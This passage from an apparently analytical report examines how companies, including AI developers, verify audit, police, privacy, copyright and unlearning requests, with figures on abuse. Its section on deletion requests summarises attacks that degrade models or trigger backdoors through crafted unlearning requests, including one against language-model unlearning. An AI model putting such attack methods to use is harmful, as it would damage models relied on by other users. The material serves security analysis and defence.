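Illinois leaves more room for obstruction. Its auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need, but a ban on notes would make it hard for them to compare a risk assessment with hundreds of pages of test results. The law partly remedies this by requiring the auditor's report to describe the methods used and the kind of information reviewed. An auditor who had to work from memory could say so there, and readers could judge the findings accordingly.

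A developer can give auditors deep access without letting them take the material away. Under the Illinois law, it can insist that auditors work at its premises. They could test the real weights on the developer's computers and keep their notes in a locked room there until the audit ends. They would leave with their conclusions but no copy of the model. Latham & Watkins suggests that developers adapt the rules they already use when outsiders need access to weights or test a model's defences.

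The EU uses a related arrangement for documents in cases that may end in a fine. The accused developer's outside lawyers and technical experts can see confidential documents, sometimes only at the Commission's offices. They must give their names in advance and may not pass the contents to the developer, which matters when the documents came from a competitor.

Supervised access leaves one conflict, over who records what the examiner does. A developer can use logs to detect a thief, but also to study the tests. Detection can depend on such records. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing more than 141,000 test transcripts, and two of the three affected organisations had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. If the Commission has a developer's logs switched off, it should keep its own, although the July rules do not require this. The developer should not have access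 to those logs, but investigators should if a model or document leaks.

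## Checking who is asking and whether the claim is true

Before acting on a demand, a company can check who is asking, whether they have the right to ask, and whether their claim is true. A false request may fail only one of these checks. Whoever posed as Investigate Europe in 2025 lied about who they were. A man who gives his real name but pretends that a performer hired him to remove her videos lies about his right to ask. The businessman who got Google to delist 150 links gave his real name and had the right to ask, but he had forged the proof of his acquittal.

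The table takes one example for each duty and shows how far current procedures go.

| Duty and example | Who is asking? | Do they have the right to ask? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright removal: Google's web form | Barely; the signature must match the typed name | The sender swears to it without proof | Google reviews notices, but has accepted obviously false ones |
| Intimate images: X's form | No | No | Partly; a reviewer can see what the image shows, but not whether the person consented |
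| Erasure: Google's European delisting form | Yes, from a document | Yes, because people ask about their own names | Partly; reviewers weigh the case, but have accepted forged court papers |
| Access to personal data: logging in | Partly; a login proves control of the account | Follows from identity | No claim to check |
| Incident reports: California's public portal | No | Anyone may report | Officials need not read the report |
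| Police emergency requests: OpenAI's procedure | Partly; a portal account proves control of a police email address | Yes, if the account holder sent the request | Mostly from the officer's own explanation |
| Audits: a digital demand from the European Commission | Yes, from a qualified electronic signature | Yes, under the AI Act | No claim to check |

Companies tend to check identity more than truth, because they can confirm who somebody is from a document or a login without knowing anything about the dispute. But checking the truth is sometimes easier, as it would have been for the notices against Press Gazette and Orosz.

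### Legal limits on asking for proof

Under Article 12(6) of the GDPR, an organisation may ask for more information only if it has reasonable doubts about who the requester is, so it cannot demand identity documents from everyone, as the law firm Timelex explains in *All you need to know about the right of access*. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators, adds in guidelines on the website of Poland's regulator, UODO, that the demand must be proportionate to the type of data and the possible damage. A chatbot developer can therefore ask for stronger proof before releasing a year of private conversations than a shop can before releasing a delivery address.

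Regulators have fined organisations for demanding too much proof of identity. In February 2022 the Dutch and Spanish authorities each fined an organisation that had asked for copies of identity documents when people requested their data, according to AKD's *The explicit role of the principles of data minimisation and necessity* (2022). The Dutch company, DPG, asked for a document as soon as somebody filled in its online form. It argued that Article 12(6) allowed this, but it should have considered case by case whether there was any doubt about the requester's identity, according to a summary by ComplyCloud, a compliance company. Regulators are still monitoring how organisations handle such rights, and 32 authorities questioned 764 organisations about erasure requests in 2025, some as part of formal investigations (EDPB, 2026).

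An attacker can exploit these limits, as Pavur did when he offered only "proportional" proof of identity. A developer's best defense is to have the requester log in, because this collects no new data. According to Alston Privacy's *EDPB issues draft guidelines on data subject access rights*, an anonymous access request is not valid, and a company that cannot identify the requester may refuse it.

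Asking for identity documents also puts honest people at risk, because the company may fail to protect the documents. Criminals bribed outsourced support staff at Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, to get customer data that included images of government identity documents, according to Kodex's *When Criminals Built Businesses Out of Your Data* (2025). A woman trying to remove an intimate image has good reason not to send a passport scan to the platform showing it. The check may also fail to stop an abusive partner who has access to her passport and can use it to pose as her.

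Someone who reports dangerous model behaviour may lose their job if their name gets out. For these reports, checking identity is the least useful of the three tests. A developer can ask an anonymous reporter for the prompt that caused the behaviour and try it. That would not confirm every true report, but it lets the developer test the claim without exposing the reporter.

### How Kodex vets police requests

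A company can reasonably ask more of a police officer, who is acting in an official role. Matt Donahue, a former FBI agent, co-founded Kodex in 2021 to help companies check police requests. KrebsOnSecurity (2022) described how the Kodex portal works. Officers sign up with a work email address, and Kodex checks that the address belongs to a real police force or government body. Kodex also gives each officer a kind of credit rating, which rises with a long record of valid requests. If an officer with no record sends an emergency request, the company sees a warning while Kodex tries to verify the emergency.

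Companies on Kodex can see whether the same officer has written to other companies, which internet addresses the officer used, and how old the email address is, but they cannot read each other's requests. A forgery that one company catches can therefore alert the others. Kodex also says that officers need additional verification before making emergency requests, and that it has blocked thousands of impostors.

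This is much better than email. By Kodex's count, about 80% of some 700 companies still accept police requests by email. Kodex sells the alternative, but its examples are convincing. One impostor tried to register from cliftonpolice.com, but the real police department in Clifton, New Jersey, uses cliftonpolice.org. Another signed up with an email address at a fake police domain created that same day.

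A hacker who has taken over a real police account is harder to stop. In mid-2025 Kodex listed compromised police domains in Italy, Thailand, Pakistan and other countries. Blocking a whole domain would also block its honest officers. Kodex says it restricted the Rio de Janeiro police domain after malicious activity, but still let a verified commander get emergency data from Discord about a planned attack on a Lady Gaga concert. The headline "2.5 Million Lives Saved" in Kodex's *100,000 Strong* counts the entire audience, but the warning about the concert was real and had to get through.

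OpenAI, which uses Kodex, received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, or about 30 a week.

### Why hackers want trusted accounts

Hackers soon targeted Kodex itself. In 2023, 404 Media's *Hackers Target Company That Vets Police Data Requests for Tech Giants* reported on hackers' conversations about Kodex accounts. Screenshots from one compromised account, apparently a national police force's, showed a page for creating requests to companies including Meta, LinkedIn, Discord, Snapchat and Coinbase. The screenshots prove that a hacker got into the account, but not that any company sent data.

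In February 2026 a seller called "lucy" advertised an account on the Kodex portal for $2,000, and nine days later offered US police email accounts for $1,000 each and forged police identification for another $500. Miller-Osborn (2026) reported the offers in *Cyber Intel Brief* for Dataminr, a company that monitors online threats. Nobody has confirmed that the accounts worked, and Kodex says fraudsters sometimes try to sell each other accounts it has already blocked. Still, the seller expected a portal account to sell for twice as much as the email account behind it.

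People who send fake emergency requests also target government portals. In 2023 US prosecutors charged two men with hacking a Drug Enforcement Administration portal connected to 16 federal databases. The men allegedly belonged to a group that specialised in such requests, according to KrebsOnSecurity.

An attacker can also disable a portal without breaking into it. On 1 October 2025, somebody sent a fraudulent legal order to the company where Kodex had registered its domain name. The company froze the domain, which took Kodex's website and portal offline for almost four hours, according to Kodex's *Update of Outage On October 1, 2025* (2025). Kodex says the attackers never gained control of the domain or saw any customer data. But police with a real emergency that morning would have needed another way to reach companies. If a company accepts requests by ordinary email during an outage, an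 attacker could disable the portal and then email a forged request.

The same features that make the portal useful make these attacks possible. Someone sending a forged email has to fool each company separately, but someone with a stolen portal account can write to all of them with the officer's good rating. The longer the officer's record of honest requests, the more useful the account is to a thief. Kodex has more than 100,000 verified police users, so if hackers controlled only one account in 1,000, they would have about 100. When a reader of KrebsOnSecurity asked about this risk, the site's author replied that Donahue was aware of it and kept each corporate customer's data separate. That limits what a hacker could see after breaking into one customer's portal, but not how many companies a hacker could write to from a stolen police account.

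Miller-Osborn advises companies to confirm every emergency request by calling the police department's publicly listed number. This would stop most people using stolen accounts, as well as impostors who supply a fake phone number. At 15 minutes a call, OpenAI would have spent seven hours on its 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026, and less than eight hours a week if it had called about all 794 requests. Verizon, which received about 35,000 emergency requests in half a year in 2021, would have needed around 48 hours of calls a day.

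A call would not stop a real officer who invents an emergency to get an ex-partner's address, because the officer would confirm the request. Somebody has to check the emergency as well as the officer's identity, perhaps by asking a supervisor.

Hijacked Kodex accounts are documented, but no public report shows one being used to obtain data from an AI developer. Any claim that they were used against OpenAI would be an inference.

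### Matching deletion requests against the training set

When someone asks a developer to remove data from a trained model, the developer can first check that the data was in the training set. The simplest way is to store a hash of every training example and reject any request for data without a match. This stops requests based on invented data, such as the random pixels used in one of the attacks on image classifiers.

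Requiring an exact match also rejects honest people, because saving a photo again in a compressed format changes its hash. If the developer accepts near matches, an attacker can make changes small enough to pass. Huang and colleagues tested six ways of measuring how closely images match, scoring each on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect detection. Most scored above 0.7 when attackers altered the images freely, but they often scored well below 0.5 when attackers kept the changes small. The hostile images then looked more like the originals than honest compressed copies did.

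A developer that still has its training data can use the submitted file only to find its own copy, then unlearn that copy. This prevents an attacker from altering the data to be unlearned, but the attacker can still choose which data the developer unlearns.

Ma, Zheng and colleagues (2024) showed in *Releasing Malevolence from Benevolence* how much damage deleting unaltered data can do. Their attacker contributes images to the training set and later asks the developer to delete exactly those images, so every hash matches. The attacker makes the images using dataset condensation, which packs information from many pictures into a few artificial ones. These images have correct labels and do not make the model worse during training.

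One test used CIFAR-10, with ten prepared images for each of the ten classes. Together these images made up 0.2% of the training data. The attacker knew the whole training set but not the model or the unlearning method. The model was initially 89.5% accurate on new images.

| Unlearning method | Accuracy after deleting 100 ordinary images | Accuracy after deleting 100 prepared images |
|---|---|---|
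| Subtract the weight changes recorded when the model trained on the images | 86.0% | 10.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 89.4% | 69.8% |
| Estimate a correction from the gradient | 89.3% | 67.4% |
| Estimate a correction from the gradient and its rate of change | 89.6% | 57.5% |

The first method left the model no better than random guessing, even when the attacker knew only 2% of the training data. An attacker with the same knowledge reduced accuracy to between 75% and 78% with the other methods. Four tools for detecting poisoned training data flagged none of the prepared images, although they caught 57.5% to 100% of the images from three older attacks.

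A model that had never trained on the prepared images scored 89.7%, so the images had added almost nothing that the rest of the data lacked, and a developer that retrained from scratch would have lost no accuracy. Ma and colleagues attribute the damage to the amount of information in the images, but it came from approximate unlearning methods that removed more than the images had contributed. The experiment covered only image classifiers and did not let the developer repair the model with other users' data. Besides testing accuracy before release, a developer could investigate any data that is unusually hard to unlearn.

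### When every item in the request is genuine

A more selective attack might survive an accuracy test. Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P. (2025), in *When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors*, hid a faint trigger in training images from several classes, without changing the labels. The trigger had little effect at first. The attacker then asked the developer to delete clean versions of some of those images. This weakened the trigger's links to the other classes, so the model began to assign any image with the trigger to the class the attacker had chosen. Someone auditing the forget set would have found only ordinary pictures with correct labels, because the images with the trigger were in the data that the attacker had not asked to delete.

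Language models have a related weakness. They can store unrelated subjects in overlapping ways, so that removing one damages another. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) exploited this in *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning*. They looked for people and things whose representations overlapped with a chosen target's, then requested the removal of those without naming the target. An AI judge scored the model's knowledge of each subject from 0 to 1. The average score fell by 0.33 for the targets and by 0.08 for unrelated subjects. Random requests of the same size lowered the targets' average score by only 0.05.

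The attack also worked, though usually less well, when the attacker could study only a smaller model from the same family. A developer that checked whether the named subjects were gone would have recorded the removal as a success.

Li, Zhu and colleagues propose checking each request for overlap with a list of protected subjects, then repairing any damage. In one test on a Llama model, unlearning reduced the targets' score from 0.84 to 0.50, and the repair brought it back to 0.80. But the repair also partly undid the erasure of the subjects that the developer was supposed to remove, whose score rose from 0.38 to 0.59.

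Checking whether requesters have the right to ask would protect against this attack better than checking the data. The attacker chose from a list of up to 100,000 subjects, and one target could require as many as 16 removals. Under the GDPR, people can ask only about themselves or somebody they represent. If a developer enforced this, a lone attacker could submit only one name, though a reputation firm with many real clients could still choose among them.

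Some harm is possible even when the requester, the right and the data are all genuine and the developer retrains perfectly. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with the median. Suppose an organisation holds five salaries of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 thousand, and publishes the median, 40 thousand. If the person earning 60 thousand asks for deletion, and the organisation uses the lower of the two middle values, the published figure changes to 30 thousand. This is the exact salary of someone who made no request.

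Cohen and colleagues also proved that, for one specially constructed task, an attacker who controls very few records can reconstruct almost the whole dataset by deleting those records one at a time. Without deletions, the task can be done with strong privacy. The attacker needs to see a new result after each deletion, which users of a large language model would rarely get. *Client-Side Probing of Deleted Ridge Statistics in Federated Unlearning* (2026) studied a system in which several participants train a shared model without pooling their data. It found that ownership checks could stop fabricated submissions but not an attacker who learned from valid ones. Handling requests in batches would give such an attacker less to compare.

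### How many mistakes are acceptable

No check is perfect, so a company has to decide which mistakes it will accept. Suppose it receives 10,000 requests, of which 5% are false. Its check catches 95% of the false ones and delays 2% of the genuine ones.

- Of the 500 false requests, the check stops 475 and lets 25 through.
- Of the 9,500 genuine requests, it delays 190.

About 71% of the requests the check stops are false, but that share depends heavily on how common abuse is. If only 0.1% of requests were false, the same check would catch nine or ten of them and delay about 200 honest people. Companies rarely publish how many requests are actually false. Attackers can also try again, and if each attempt had an independent 5% chance of succeeding, someone who made ten attempts would have about a 40% chance of at least one success.

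A small host could accept these error rates for copyright notices. The 25 false notices would hide pages that their owners could ask the host to restore, and the 190 delays would leave some pirated copies online a little longer. At the volume Google received in 2025, the same rates would delay about 95 million genuine reports. Google needs to let senders with good records through faster, which gives adversaries a reason to impersonate them.

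For access requests, 25 mistakes are far too many. Each could give a stranger somebody's private conversations, and the company could not get them back. Delays matter much less because the law allows a month to respond. A developer would do better with a stricter check that let one false request through, even if it made 1,900 honest people wait a few days. The same applies to unlearning, where one hostile request could damage the model for every user and a short wait harms almost nobody.

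In an emergency, someone could die if a developer complies with a fake police request or delays a real one. A ten-minute call to the police agency's publicly listed number is a reasonable compromise, but a two-day review is too slow.

Victims of intimate image abuse should not have to wait while strangers copy the picture. A platform could hide the image immediately and finish checking the request before deleting the image or sharing its fingerprint. The delay would then not harm the 190 genuine requesters, but people who had posted lawful pictures would have them hidden for a day or two.

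Incident reports should get the most lenient check. Reading 25 false reports at 15 minutes each would take about six hours, while one of the 190 delayed reports might be the first warning that a developer has lost control of a model.

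## Limits on volume and penalties for false requests

Every check takes staff time, so a company under attack may want to cap the number of requests it accepts. But a mandatory duty applies to each valid request separately. If a platform reads 5,000 reports of intimate images a day and sets the rest aside, it still has to act within 48 hours on a valid request from the woman who sent report number 5,001. US copyright law has no daily maximum either. Google can limit how many notices an account sends through its web form, but a claim sent by email or post has the same legal effect.

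### What the law lets a company refuse

Article 12(5) of the GDPR lets an organisation refuse an access or erasure request, or charge a reasonable fee based on its administrative costs, if the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive".

The EU's Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, has a stricter rule for notices about illegal content. Article 23, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires platforms to warn anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices, then stop processing that person's notices for a reasonable period. Platforms must consider how many bad notices the person sent, what share of their notices were bad, how serious the misuse was and, where possible, what they intended. Considering the share protects large honest senders, because 1,000 bad notices out of a million suggest carelessness rather than an attack, unlike ten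 out of ten.

Platforms have hardly used this rule against false notices. In the second half of 2025, the largest platforms reported 438 suspensions for repeatedly sending unfounded notices and 1,654,304 for repeatedly filing unfounded complaints, which were mainly appeals against the platforms' own decisions, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*. YouTube accounted for more than 1.5 million of the suspensions for complaints. The platforms' figures may miss some action against false notices. For example, YouTube says that it closes tens of thousands of accounts a year for trying to abuse its copyright tools, presumably under its own rules.

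Article 23 could apply to an AI developer's public image gallery, but probably not to a private chatbot. Separately, companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models must act on a copyright complaint within a reasonable time unless it is "manifestly unfounded" or they have already answered an identical one from the same rights holder, according to Slaughter and May's *Mining the Copyright Chapter of the GPAI Code*. An earlier draft would have let them refuse complaints that were "unfounded or excessive", as Taylor Wessing's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) reported. The final text leaves out "excessive", so they cannot refuse complaints just because there are too many.

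An attacker can also get around the exception for identical complaints by rewording each one, which a chatbot can do in seconds. Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, says in its *Transparency Report Update* (2026) that people who abuse takedown rules increasingly use AI.

The Take It Down Act has no exception for repeat abusers. A platform that fell behind could only argue that it had "reasonably" complied.

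### The optician and the newsletter subscriber

In 2023 a man living in Austria subscribed to the newsletter of Brillen Rottler, a family-run optician in Arnsberg, Germany. Thirteen days later he sent the company an access request. Brillen Rottler refused it, citing press reports, blog posts and lawyers' newsletters that described how he subscribed to companies' newsletters, asked for his data and then claimed compensation. He said his request was legitimate, repeated it, and demanded at least €1,000 for the harm he claimed the refusal had caused. The optician asked the local court to declare that it owed him nothing, and the court referred several questions to the EU's Court of Justice.

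The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 19 March 2026 that even a first access request can be excessive. The GDPR mentions repetition only as an example of excess, so the number of requests is not decisive, according to the Court's *Monthly Case Law Digest March 2026* (2026). The test is whether the request is an abuse of rights. To prove abuse, the organisation must show that the request met the formal conditions without serving the purpose of the right, and that the person intended to gain an advantage by creating those conditions artificially.

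The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026) lists the factors to consider:

- whether the person had any obligation to provide the data;
- why they provided it;
- how much time passed before they asked for access;
- how they behaved.

A history of similar requests and claims against other companies can also count, but only if other evidence supports it, according to the legal analysis *C-526/24 Brillen Rottler* (2026). The organisation still bears the burden of proof, and courts must interpret the exception narrowly. Arthur Cox's *Brillen Rottler* concludes that a company needs documented evidence for each refusal and cannot adopt a blanket policy. Arthur Cox's *A Summary of 2025’s Key CJEU Data Protection Judgments* explains that the Court had taken a similar position on regulators, which must show that a person who files many complaints had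 some purpose other than protecting their rights.

Refusing remains risky because the Court also held that a wrongful refusal can entitle the person to compensation. But claimants must prove that they suffered actual damage, and they get nothing if their own conduct was the main cause of that damage. Someone who hands over data only to set up a claim therefore cannot get compensation for losing control of it. This may discourage such schemes more than the right to refuse, because it removes the payment. The Court left the judges in Arnsberg to decide the man's claim.

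The ruling helps an AI developer most against somebody who uses their own name and follows a known pattern. It might also cover a user who requests a safety classifier's scores to get around the classifier, since that user isn't trying to check whether the developer handles personal data lawfully. But the developer would have to prove the user's purpose, and the Court's factors could count against the developer if the user had been an ordinary customer for a year. If an attacker used an invented name, the developer would also have no press coverage of the attacker to cite.

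In November 2025 the European Commission proposed making it easier for organisations to refuse requests. They would still have to prove abuse, but only to a "reasonable" standard, according to Faegre Drinker's *Court of Justice of the European Union Rules That a First Data*. The change would help companies facing organised claims, but it would also make it easier to turn away a journalist or a banned user with an awkward but legitimate reason to ask.

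### More accounts and longer queues

A company may still limit how quickly it accepts requests through a particular form. Suppose it allows each account 100 requests a day. Google linked at least 65 accounts to the two men it sued in 2023. Under that limit, 65 accounts could have sent 6,500 requests a day, enough to report all 117,000 URLs in the case in 18 days.

A limit of ten a day would have stretched the same attack over six months. It would also have stopped a small publisher from reporting 50 pirated copies in one afternoon. Daily limits would hinder the largest honest senders most. Link-Busters reported about 8.8 million URLs a day in 2025, so it would need almost 88,000 accounts to stay within a limit of 100 a day per account. A per-account limit works only if accounts are hard to get, for example because the company checks who is opening them.

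Requests that get through join a queue. Let A be the number that arrive each day and S the number that staff can review each day. When A is larger than S, the backlog after t days is (A − S)t. A request that arrives then waits (A − S)t / S days if staff work through the queue in order.

Suppose staff can review 5,000 requests a day and normally receive 3,500 genuine ones. An attacker with 65 accounts adds 6,500 a day, which brings the total to 10,000. The backlog then grows by 5,000 requests, or one day's work, every day, so a request that arrives two days into the attack waits two days. The table shows what happens if the attack lasts a week.

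| Deadline | Backlog above which new requests will be late | When the backlog reaches that level | How long new requests keep missing the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 10,000 | After 2 days | About 22 days |
| 72 hours | 15,000 | After 3 days | About 17 days |
| One month | 150,000 | Never in a one-week attack | None |

The effects outlast the attack because the staff have little spare capacity. By the end of the week the backlog is 35,000 requests, and they can reduce it by only 1,500 a day, so clearing it takes another 23 days. If all the genuine requests concerned intimate images, each day of late answers would expose the platform to a maximum penalty of about $186 million, though the FTC would be very unlikely to seek that much.

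No developer is likely to receive thousands of incident reports a day, but ten a day would cause the same problem on a smaller scale for a team that could investigate only five. If the 72-hour deadline in New York and Illinois ran from the time a report arrived, then by the fourth day the deadline for each new report would pass before the team opened it.

### Sorting senders by record

A company can protect some requests by reordering the queue. In the example above, suppose that 3,000 of the 3,500 genuine requests come from senders with a good record, and that staff always handle those first. These senders get an answer the same day. Everyone else shares the remaining capacity of 2,000 a day with the attacker, and first-time senders start missing the 48-hour deadline after about 19 hours of the attack, instead of two days. That might be acceptable for copyright, but it would be a bad way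 to handle intimate images, because most victims have never sent a request before.

YouTube has the best figures on how abuse differs between open and restricted channels. Its copyright webform is open to anyone who is logged in, and in 2025 YouTube's reviewers judged more than 6% of the removal requests sent through it to be likely false claims of ownership. That rate was more than ten times that of all its other removal tools, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In the first half of 2021 the webform's rate was 8.6%, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processes 4 Million Content ID Claims Per Day, Transparency Report Reveals*.

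YouTube's figures for July to December 2023 allow a comparison of individual tools.

| Tool | Who can use it | Active users | Removal requests | Rejected as abusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public webform | Anyone with an account | 169,424 | 1,527,846 | 6.17% |
| Copyright Match Tool | Members of YouTube's partner programme, and people who have sent a valid request | 98,503 | 2,222,304 | 0.96% |
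| Enterprise Webform | Approved users | 2,064 | 3,390,191 | 0.00% |

These rates imply roughly 94,000 abusive requests through the public form and 21,000 through the Match Tool in six months. Both totals include only the abuse that reviewers caught. Reviewers may also examine requests from approved companies less closely, which would make the restricted tools look safer than they are.

Some false claims succeed. In the summer of 2026, YouTube took down the whole channel of the Georgian news outlet Monitori over copyright claims against three videos, one of which showed luxury handbags belonging to a politician's wife. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) described a market in which senders charge up to $5,000 to remove reporting from social media with fake claims.

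Restricted access to YouTube's copyright tools is hard on small rights holders. A musician who has never sent a notice must find each copy and report it through the webform. One valid request gives the musician access to the Match Tool, which looks for more copies of the removed video. But Content ID, the system that automatically scans uploads for a rights holder's work, was open to only 7,626 approved partners in 2025, while 295,531 people and companies used the webform. YouTube mainly looks for a history of valid requests when reviewing applications, and it tells rejected applicants they can reapply after 90 days.

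YouTube has good reason to be strict, because one faulty file in Content ID can affect thousands of videos. A news channel once uploaded public NASA footage of a Mars rover, and the system made claims against other channels that had used it, including NASA's own. That appears to have been a mistake, but an attacker with the same access could do similar damage on purpose.

A good record also does not limit how many requests a sender makes. Copyright owners reported another 3.4 billion URLs to Google between May and early December 2026, according to Van der Sar's *Google's Frozen DMCA Report Misses 3.4 Billion URLs, Raw Data Shows*. Most of the URLs reported by November's largest sender, Pornhub's parent company, were not in Google's search index. These claims may all have been honest, but Google still had to process them.

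### Why lawsuits rarely deter false notices

Under section 512(f) of the DMCA, someone who knowingly lies about infringement in a takedown notice owes damages and legal fees, but only if the company acts on the notice. A company that rejects a false notice cannot use this section to recover the cost of staff time spent on it.

In *A 512(f) Plaintiff Wins at Trial!*, Eric Goldman, a law professor who has followed these cases for years, could name only one earlier case in which a plaintiff had won against a defendant who fought back. In that case, the voting machine maker Diebold had to pay $125,000 in 2004 for using copyright notices to get leaked internal emails about flaws in its machines taken offline. The plaintiff in the new case, Alper Automotive, needed a three-day trial to win.

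The best-known case ended in a confidential settlement, with no public award. In 2007 Universal Music had YouTube remove Stephanie Lenz's home video of her children running around a kitchen while a Prince song played in the background. An appeals court held that before sending a notice, copyright owners must consider fair use, which covers certain uses that need no permission. But senders who sincerely believe the use was unlawful are protected, even if their belief is unreasonable.

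This makes lying very hard to prove, because a victim seldom has evidence of what the sender was thinking. Goldman's *In 512(f), the “F” Stands for “Futility”* reports that the judge in *Shaffer v. Kavarnos* decided that the evidence fell "just short" and that neither side was fully credible. Goldman's *Copyright Takedown Notices May Be Affecting Your Washing Machine Options* describes another court's ruling that section 512(f) covers false claims of infringement but not of authorship or ownership. If other courts agreed, the clause might not cover someone who back-dated a copy of an article and claimed to own it.

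Goldman (2026) observes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that plaintiffs under section 512(f) win mostly when the defendant doesn't appear in court. Goldman (2025) reports in *Viral DRM Awarded Damages for Its 512(f) Claims, But At What Cost?* that one court issued eight such default judgments for a single company on one day in March 2025. The awards can be small. When the group Straight Pride UK used a copyright notice to remove a blog post by the writer Hotham, Hotham and Automattic sued and won by default. The court awarded $960 for Hotham's lost time, $1,860 for Automattic's staff time and $22,264 in legal fees, according to the law firm Finnegan.

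A hired sender who earns $5,000 for a removal and risks an award of about $25,000 would lose money on average only if the chance of having to pay were more than one in five. That chance is close to zero for someone who signs with an invented name. Suing a foreign sender by name may not help much, since the victim might have to enforce the judgment in another country. Google's lawsuit against two men in Vietnam brought an injunction but no money.

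Penalties work better when a false claim produces payments that investigators can trace. In late 2021, US prosecutors charged two men with taking millions of dollars in YouTube advertising revenue by posing as rights holders. People who want an article removed don't collect money from the platform, so investigators would have to trace the client who hired the sender.

Lawmakers could set a fixed minimum award, so that victims did not have to prove their losses, or punish careless falsehoods as well as deliberate ones. Punishing carelessness would also threaten honest people who misunderstand copyright and so make many mistakes. A photographer working alone would have much more to fear from it than a large company with lawyers. A minimum award for deliberate lies seems safer, although victims still could not collect it from anonymous senders.

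### Deposits and fees

With a refundable deposit, the sender would pay before anyone had to identify them. Suppose each request required a $50 deposit, which the sender would lose if the company found the request false. If reviewers caught 95% of false requests, an attacker sending 6,500 a day would lose about $309,000 daily. If reviewers wrongly rejected 2% of an honest sender's requests, that sender would lose an average of $1 per request.

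The deposit would do little against a targeted attack. Someone charging $5,000 to remove one investigation could easily risk $50, and would get it back if the request succeeded. A poor claimant might be unable to pay. A student who found fake nude images of herself at 20 addresses would need $1,000 immediately, even if it would later be refunded. Paying by card would also reveal her name to the platform.

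Honest bulk senders would pay most of a flat, nonrefundable fee. At one cent per URL, the attack on 117,000 URLs in Google's lawsuit would have cost $1,170, and Link-Busters would have owed $32 million for its 2025 reports.

Companies mostly cannot introduce such charges themselves. The GDPR makes requests free unless they are manifestly unfounded or excessive. A copyright notice is complete without a payment, so a host that ignored a notice because it came without a deposit could lose its safe harbour. The Take It Down Act also does not require payment for a valid request.

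If lawmakers allowed deposits for copyright notices, they could exempt each sender's first few requests, but an attacker with many accounts would get the exemption on each one. Lawmakers would also have to decide who keeps the forfeited money. A company that kept it would earn $50 whenever it called a request false, so the money should go to the person whose material the sender tried to remove.

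## Counter-notice, restoration and public records

Fines and deposits do not restore material that a false notice has taken offline. US copyright law relies on the counter-notice for that, and section 512(g) of Title 17 of the U.S. Code sets out the procedure.

### From counter-notice to restoration

Only the subscriber, meaning the customer who stored the material with the host, can file a counter-notice. It must contain, at least in substance:

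- the subscriber's signature;
- the material that the host removed, and where it used to be;
- a statement, under penalty of perjury, that the subscriber believes in good faith that the removal was a mistake or a misidentification;
- the subscriber's name, address and telephone number;
- the subscriber's consent to the jurisdiction of a US federal court, and agreement to accept legal papers from the accuser.

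The subscriber therefore swears to a belief about the dispute itself, which the accuser did not have to do.

The host must promptly send the accuser a copy and restore the material between 10 and 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, which is normally two to three weeks. The accuser can prevent the restoration by telling the host in time that they have sued to stop the subscriber's alleged infringement. The host does not have to judge whether the lawsuit has any merit.

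Few senders of false notices would sue. A lawsuit costs money and attracts attention, and the owner of an American work must register the copyright first, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17*. A subscriber who answers a false notice should therefore usually get the material back. But the accuser still gains at least two weeks, which could be enough to hide a critical analysis of a new AI model while people are deciding whether to use it. The accuser can also send another notice under a different name. If a new notice arrived one business day after each restoration, and the host accepted every one, the analysis would be online for about one business day in eleven.

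The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 Report* (2020) concluded that the waiting period was too long for lawful speech and too short for copyright owners to prepare a lawsuit. It suggested that Congress consider a way to resolve disputes outside the courts. Mozilla had argued that providers should be free to restore material immediately when they have good reason.

A counter-notice also exposes the subscriber, because the accuser receives a copy that includes the subscriber's name and address. An attacker could send a false notice just to find out who writes an anonymous blog about an AI company. This would be easier than getting a subpoena, but it works only if the writer files a counter-notice.

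Not filing a counter-notice is also risky. Hosts must have a policy for closing the accounts of repeat infringers, and the U.S. Copyright Office warns that several takedown notices may lead to closure. A safety researcher who publishes all her test data from one account could lose the account and all the data on it over false notices about a few files.

### Search engines and the Helsinki Times case

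Search engines do not have to follow these steps, because the duty to restore covers material that a subscriber stored on the provider's own system, not links to other websites. A search engine that removes a link in good faith keeps its legal protection even if it never puts the link back. Google accepts counter-notices, but says only that it "may reinstate the link".

The law sets no timetable for Google to restore a page, so it can do so much faster or much more slowly than a host would. It restored Press Gazette's first article about a day after the outlet asked for comment. Helsinki Times (2026) says that false notices kept some of its consumer guides and specialist reporting out of Google's results for months, while its counter-notices were "stuck in an endless queue". Affiliated sites had the same problem.

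This is the newspaper's own account, so it deserves some caution, but others describe similar delays. In July 2026 an unnamed online gambling executive told Press Gazette that most victims did not know how to recover efficiently and were stuck for weeks or months. Removal is much quicker. Google says it processes requests sent through its web form in about six hours on average.

Site owners also have to find out about the removal before they can contest it. Google says it often does not know who owns a site or how to reach them. It notifies owners who have registered with Search Console, its service for people who run websites. These notices can arrive late, as in a case described in Search Engine Roundtable's *Are Google Search Console DMCA Takedown Notifications Broken?*

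### Why so few people object

Companies often receive counter-notices for less than 1% of the material they remove, according to research reviewed in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement* (Fiala and Husovec, 2022). Unless nearly all removals are correct, a rate this low means that most wrongful removals go unchallenged. If a host removes 1,000 items, 50 of them wrongly, and receives counter-notices for 1% of the total, at least 40 of the wrongful removals receive no counter-notice.

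Service providers and copyright owners disagree about what the low rate means. In interviews with Urban and colleagues, providers called the procedure inadequate, while senders of notices tended to see it as a meaningful safeguard that people seldom need. The providers have the better argument, because the safeguard cannot help people who never hear that their material was removed.

Fiala and Husovec suggest four reasons why people who do know about a removal may still not object:

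- The material is worth less to them than the effort of complaining.
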